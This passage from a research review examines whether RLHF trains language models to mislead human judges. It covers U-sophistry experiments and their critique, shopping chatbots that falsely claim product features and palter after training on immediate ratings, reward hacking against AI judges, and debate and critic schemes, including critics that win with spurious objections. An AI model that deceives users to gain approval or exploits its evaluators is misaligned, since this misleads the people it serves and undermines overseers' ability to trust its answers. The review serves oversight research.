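Chandna and colleagues had the computing power to retrain only one of the three versions, reading with the general reward model. Each run with full passages took eight high-end processors about three days. Their first run used the original setup and reproduced the original pattern in training, with a rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. They then made three changes:

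- They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process much longer texts.
- They gave the full passage to both the answering model and the reward model.
- They had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the instructions for both models.

To isolate the effect of the passages, they also ran a version with the new model and instructions but the original restrictions on what each model could read.

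| Setup | What the models could read | Accuracy before RLHF | Accuracy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened passage; none for the reward model | about 52% | about 50% |
| New model and instructions | Shortened passage; none for the reward model | not stated | close to chance |
| New model and instructions | Full passage for both | 49% | 72% |

Each question has two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the original model was close to that even before RLHF. When both models could read the passages, training on the general reward model improved accuracy by 23 points, which reverses the finding that RLHF did not make answers more correct. Comparing the last two rows shows that access to the passages accounted for most of the difference.

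The middle row also weakens one of the critics' claims. They write that the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy was "entirely due" to the missing text, but that pattern had already disappeared in the middle setup, where the text was still missing. The newer model or the new instructions must have helped remove it, and Chandna and colleagues did not test those two changes separately. They argue that the original finding is fragile either way.

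The answers may still have become more misleading even though that pattern disappeared. If the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, the arguments may have become more convincing without becoming more correct, which Wen and colleagues call U-sophistry. Only human judges could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

The most favorable result has the same gap. Its 72% accuracy leaves 28% of answers wrong, and no one measured how often judges would have approved those. If the false positive rate had again risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, judges would have caught a smaller proportion of the wrong answers. But the share of all answers that were wrong and approved would still have fallen from about 24% to 20%, because there were fewer wrong answers to approve. The re-run therefore refutes the finding about correctness in this setting, but it did not test the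 finding about false positives under better conditions.

Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the version that used the task-specific reward model. Its reward model had no access to the passage either, so they saw no reason to expect more reliable results from it.

### The programming result

The programming experiment is less vulnerable to this critique. It based the reward on running each program, so a model could not earn it with a plausible argument. But Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code truncated about 30–35% of the problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which could have hidden information the model needed. It also limited each program to 384 tokens. A tight limit favors dense code with few helper functions, which Wen and colleagues had identified as one reason judges made mistakes.

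When Chandna and colleagues first posted their critique, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result, but they did not retrain the programming model to check.

The result is also limited because the reward came from two easy tests rather than human feedback. The researchers chose these tests because judges use similar ones, and training on them should produce programs that pass similar tests whether or not the programs work. The result is good evidence that optimizing for a superficial check makes that kind of check less useful to people, but weaker evidence about rewards learned from human verdicts. Only ten judges took part, and the increase in their individual error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

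### The reply from the original team

The original researchers replied in the version of the critique posted in December 2025. They said the flaws in the reward models were part of the design and described the experiment as a model organism, a system built to study a problem under controlled conditions. They had not instructed the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. Yet the trained model misled real people, who differed considerably from the reward models, so the researchers still considered the behavior unintended.

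They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who do not have time to check a long document. They argued that this was realistic because many developers cannot afford to train on long texts, and popular training software routinely shortens them. Earlier studies of human judges had also restricted access to the QuALITY passages.

Chandna and colleagues had already objected to that comparison. The judges in the earlier work had other help, such as an opposing argument or a tool that verified quotations, and the original paper does not explain that the missing passage was a deliberate choice. Describing the experiment as a model organism is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have studied "a standard RLHF pipeline". The original team acknowledged that intention is a matter of degree and that people could draw the line in different places. The more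 important dispute is how much the experiment shows about training in which the model can find the right answer and the reward can distinguish it from wrong answers.

The defense is stronger for WebGPT than for RLHF in general. WebGPT's reward model also had no access to evidence that the browsing model left out, so a reward model without access to the source is an extreme version of a real situation. But WebGPT's reward model did receive genuine quotations, and the browsing model had access to the full text of the pages it opened. The browsing model could usually raise its score by finding better evidence, which the reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment often could not do. The size of the effect they found is therefore not an estimate of the effect in WebGPT.

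Chandna and colleagues call it "clearly true" in theory that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about whether, or how strongly, the incentive takes effect when paid annotators give the feedback.

### Shopping advice and hindsight

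Two papers from 2025 provide evidence that does not depend on missing text. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. The chatbot could therefore always have answered honestly, if necessary by saying that the table did not list the feature.

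Another language model played the customers during training. In ordinary RLHF, it rated the conversation as soon as it had decided what to buy. In the alternative, which Liang and colleagues call hindsight simulation, it rated the conversation only after being told whether the product met its requirements. The researchers then had 200 people use the resulting chatbots and rate them before and after finding out what they had bought.

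| Measure in the human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The actual benefit is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and positive for a suitable product, with 1 for the cheapest suitable one. On average, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing. But their immediate ratings were about the same as those for the more honest chatbot, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have seen no problem.

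*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined more closely what the models trained on immediate ratings had learned. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The researchers varied what the product table showed about the feature a customer wanted and recorded how often the chatbot claimed the product had it.

| What the table said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
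|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training does not seem to have confused the model about the facts. Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities it gave each answer to measure its internal beliefs. Those beliefs changed less than its claims to customers did. By contrast, when the model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment gave a wrong answer, it often had no way to determine the right one.

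Liang and colleagues also measured paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, for example by telling an investor that a fund has had strong returns without mentioning its high risks. Paltering, the closest of their categories to cherry-picking, rose by 57.8% after RLHF. However, a language model did the labeling, and people who labeled the same kinds of answers barely agreed with one another (their Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The figures for false claims about products are more reliable, because the researchers could compare each claim with the table.

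The shopping experiments show that training on immediate approval can make a small model mislead people even when it has the information to be honest. They do not show how often this happens with human feedback, because a language model provided the training ratings, and a more skeptical one might have led the chatbots to behave differently. The customers also could not check a claim before rating it, while WebGPT's labelers could at least compare each claim with a quotation. This makes the experiments more like training on users' ratings, where the critics of Wen and colleagues already accept that the problem occurs.

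### Rewards in 2026

Newer reward models still have weaknesses that training could exploit. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available at the time, and found that problems with answer length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to fix them. The researchers reduced some of the simpler biases after training, using little labeled data and without making the reward models worse overall. Biases in a reward model alone don't show that people will make more mistakes, because people may notice what the model missed.

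The choice of reward can also matter a great deal when persuasion is the explicit goal. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarding models only for how far they changed someone's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behavior. Some of this was fabrication, which the researchers traced to both deception and hallucination. They then started from stronger models, gave explicit guidance on acceptable strategies, and based the reward on the model's methods as well as its persuasiveness. Together, these changes made the models better behaved and more persuasive.

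## Debate and other ways to expose missing evidence

A labeler who sees only an answer and its references usually cannot tell what the model left out. Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, so that an opponent could quote the evidence missing from a one-sided case. OpenAI predicted in its announcement that citing sources would eventually "not be enough to evaluate factual accuracy", and hoped that debate would help. WebGPT did not use debate, so the evidence on whether it helps comes from other experiments.

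### How an opponent changes the reward

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models receive the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing faults in the other's case. After training, users need only the opening answer, because a model that has faced capable opponents should have learned to give answers that survive criticism.

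In the earlier standing desk example, an opponent could win by quoting the trial that the one-sided answer left out. The first model would then do better to mention that trial itself.

Irving and colleagues describe the difference in logical notation. Let $H$ be the judge's verdict, with 1 for approval. Training for approval alone looks for an answer $x$ to a question $q$ such that $H(q,x)=1$. A debate with a single reply sets a harder test:

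$$\exists x\ \forall y:\quad H(q,x,y)=1$$

In words, there must be an answer that the judge still approves after hearing any possible reply $y$. The one-sided answer about standing desks may pass the first test, but it fails the second if hearing about the omitted trial would change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues also proved that, with enough turns and perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks could settle problems far harder than those whose answers it is thought able to check alone. They present this as an analogy, since real judges and models are not perfect.

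Debate depends on the assumption, stated by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This assumption is less likely to hold for cherry-picking because the opponent has no false statement to refute, and must instead find the missing passage and convince the judge that it matters.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" tested a simple version of the problem. Two programs, one honest and one dishonest, saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. These pixels were always genuine, but the dishonest program could choose misleading ones. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen in a debate, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to commit to a false answer at the start, and 74.4%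 of the time if the dishonest one could change its answer.

The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line. Debaters who can only quote sources have a similar handicap, as GopherCite did when no page stated that Red Bull doesn't give people wings.

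An opponent would also have to be very reliable to offset strong selection. In the extreme version of the earlier best-of-*n* example, 5% of answers were one-sided and always scored highest, so best-of-64 returned one 96% of the time. Suppose that an opponent now replies to every candidate and independently exposes a share $f$ of the one-sided ones, which the judge then ranks below all the fair answers. The chance that a one-sided answer wins becomes approximately

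$$1-\left(1-0.05\,(1-f)\right)^{64}$$

If the opponent exposes half of the one-sided answers, a one-sided answer still wins 80% of the time. This falls to 27% if the opponent exposes 90% of them, and to 3% if it exposes 99%. The opponent must expose about 98% to keep selection from making one-sided answers more common. If the preference for one-sided answers were weaker, the opponent would need to expose a smaller share.

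### Judges who saw only quotations

In early experiments, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got better results with longer debates in which the judges could not read the text. The questions were about science fiction stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. They could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions before each new round.

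Michael and colleagues compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge did not know when. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person judges a knowledgeable but untrustworthy system without help from an opposing debater.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of questions but had language models do the arguing.

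| Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 76% | 54% |

Without any arguments, Khan's human judges were right 60% of the time and the model judges 48%.

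The mistakes in Michael and colleagues' experiment show why an opponent helped. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after a consultation, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Judges in consultations saw more of the story than judges in debates (5.8% compared with 3.5%), so seeing more genuine quotations did not protect them. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest side failed to use important evidence, which contributed to 46% of the wrong verdicts. More skilled honest debaters might correct this, although dishonest debaters would presumably improve too.

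GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. It offered few quotations and often repeated them. It also defended wrong answers badly, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose them.

Khan and colleagues provide the result most directly relevant to WebGPT. They used best-of-*n* to select the arguments that another model, which had not read the story, rated most persuasive. As *n* grew, a lone adviser improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. In debates, where an opponent could reply, more persuasive models had a greater advantage when defending the right answer, and accuracy rose.

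The comparison probably overstates the benefit for ordinary systems. An adviser who must defend a wrong answer half the time is less trustworthy than WebGPT, which usually had no incentive to favor wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight, notes this kind of criticism and describes a stronger baseline called double consultancy.

In a double consultancy, two advisers argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. If this works nearly as well as debate, much of debate's benefit comes from hearing both sides rather than from the exchange between them.

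Khan and colleagues also stress that their method needs verified evidence. Without the check on quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell. WebGPT's quote command would meet this requirement. However, each story was only about 7,000 tokens long, and both debaters had all of it. On the web, neither side can be sure it has found all the relevant evidence.

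### Debates about real claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to WebGPT's in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Two copies of GPT-4o debated whether claims about COVID-19 were true, citing sources the researchers supplied. The 68 judges held either mainstream or skeptical views about the disease. They gave a verdict before and after each session and could question the debaters.

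Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser and 8.6% of debates. Skeptical judges improved by seven points with debate and five with a single adviser, and the difference in their final accuracy was not statistically significant.

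When judges started with the right verdict and a single adviser argued against it, only 49.3% were still right at the end. These advisers had sources to cite, so citations alone did not keep judges from being misled.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, found that debate made people's judgments more accurate but did not reliably do the same for models. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The study had 507 human participants across five experiments, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and its final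 accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Rahman and colleagues had found more promising results. Their model judges, given profiles that imitated the human participants, reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the humans. Together, the studies give little support for replacing human judges with an untested model.

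### Critics instead of full debates

In a simpler arrangement, one model answers and another criticizes the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes earlier research which found that such critiques help people spot flaws in summaries and computer code. The critics also invented problems, and larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticize.

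Elasky and colleagues tested critics on programming and logic problems with known answers. The critic could agree with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding a critic to the answering model's own defense improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two.

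The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of simply accepting them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the first condition suggests that a critic of WebGPT's answers would need to run its own searches. If it saw only the answer and its references, it might catch an unsupported claim, but it could recognize an omission only if it already knew the subject.

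Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit. A critic alone would therefore require far fewer resources than a full debate. Rebuttals may matter more during training, when the critic can learn to exploit the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, while a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI model instead of a person.) The solver's reward was the share $r$ of the judge's votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was $1-r$.

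Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. The gain was small, but maintaining accuracy matters more in practice, since a developer without known answers cannot tell when to stop training.

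The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favored long texts. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A word limit is a drawback in disputes about evidence, where a critic may need space to explain why an omitted study matters.

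### Why checking citations leaves omissions untouched

Automatically checking whether sources support an answer's claims would take fewer resources than debate or a critic. *ALCE* (2023) introduced an automatic benchmark for answers with citations, and a developer could use a similar check as a reward. This would discourage statistics that do not appear in the cited source and citations that are irrelevant. A model could still exploit errors in the check, but a good check should reduce many of the faults that auditors have found in search assistants and research agents.

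It would not discourage cherry-picking, though. Like citation recall and precision, it would take no account of evidence that the answer does not cite.

Filtering out answers with unsupported claims could even make one-sided answers slightly more common among those that remain. Suppose that 5 of 100 answers are one-sided and have perfect citations, while 19 of the 95 fair answers contain an unsupported caveat. Removing those 19 leaves 81 answers, all with accurate citations, and raises the one-sided share from 5% to 6.2%.

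A check that rewards fairness would need evidence from outside the answer. A second model could search for the best contrary passages, and the reward could depend on whether the answer addressed them. This would bring back much of the effort that debate requires, along with the problem of deciding which passages deserve a mention.

### Harder questions, finer labels and open sources

To address unreliable sources, Nakano and colleagues suggested using questions chosen to make the model fail. Such questions could also target selective quotation. One could be about a treatment whose early successes later trials failed to repeat. But the model would learn from its failures only if labelers noticed them, and labelers might still reward a one-sided answer unless whoever chose the question also gave them the later trials.

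More detailed labels have a similar limitation. If labelers scored support, source quality and relevance separately instead of giving one overall rating, a developer could give more weight to the first two. Labelers could also score completeness, which would address omissions directly, but those scores would be reliable only if the labelers knew what a complete answer should contain.

A judge who opens the cited sources can find omitted contrary evidence only if it is on one of those pages, for example in the paragraph after the quotation. Otherwise, the judge would have to search for it elsewhere.

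Questioning the model seems to be a weak substitute for an opponent. Evans and colleagues suggested that users ask follow-up questions, but the judges in Michael and colleagues' consultations could do that, and dishonest human advisers still deceived them 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that letting judges ask questions during debates did not improve their accuracy. Someone who doesn't know that a piece of evidence exists will have difficulty asking about it.

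### Objections to debate

Rewarding models for persuading a judge seems likely to make them better at deceiving. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this worry but replied that models trained on other rewards can also learn to deceive, and that debate at least rewards a second model for exposing the deception. They also let both models argue for the same answer, so that neither has to defend something false. Khan and colleagues' results support the reply for short stories, but the critics that exploited their judges show that the second model can itself deceive.

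An honest opponent may need far more effort than a dishonest one, because two favorable quotations are easy to find but showing that they are unrepresentative could require reading a whole field's literature. The original theory of debate had a related problem, since it assumed that the honest side could do an enormous amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces forms of debate in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even if its opponent can use exponentially more. The proof concerns formal computations and does not guarantee that an honest debater can find a missing study.

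A debate between "yes" and "no" has no winner when the fair answer to a contested question is that the evidence is mixed. Irving and colleagues would let a model argue that the question cannot be settled, and reward it if it can justify that claim. They admit that debate would become useless if models could win every time by claiming ignorance.

Debate also follows one line of argument at a time, while a fair judgment often combines many studies. Irving and colleagues suggest having one model summarize all the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of it. If the first model claims that 1,000 studies show an average benefit of a certain size, it must also state the average for each half of the studies. If the overall figure is wrong, the figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. After about ten steps, the models disagree about a single study,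 which the judge can read. This works for an average, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works when the evidence combines in more complex ways. The models would also have to agree on which studies to include, and disputes about cherry-picking are often about that choice.

Judges may also believe whatever fits their existing opinions. Rahman's and Carro's experiments suggest that debate can move people toward the truth despite false beliefs, though many judges remained wrong. Irving and colleagues had proposed using several judges, and Carro and colleagues found that a weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among judges was less dependable. In panels of copies of the same language model, judges who started in the minority switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

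A judge cannot weigh evidence that neither debater has found, and two copies of WebGPT could easily have missed the same page. None of these experiments had debaters search the open web and then measured whether the winning answers quoted the evidence more fairly.
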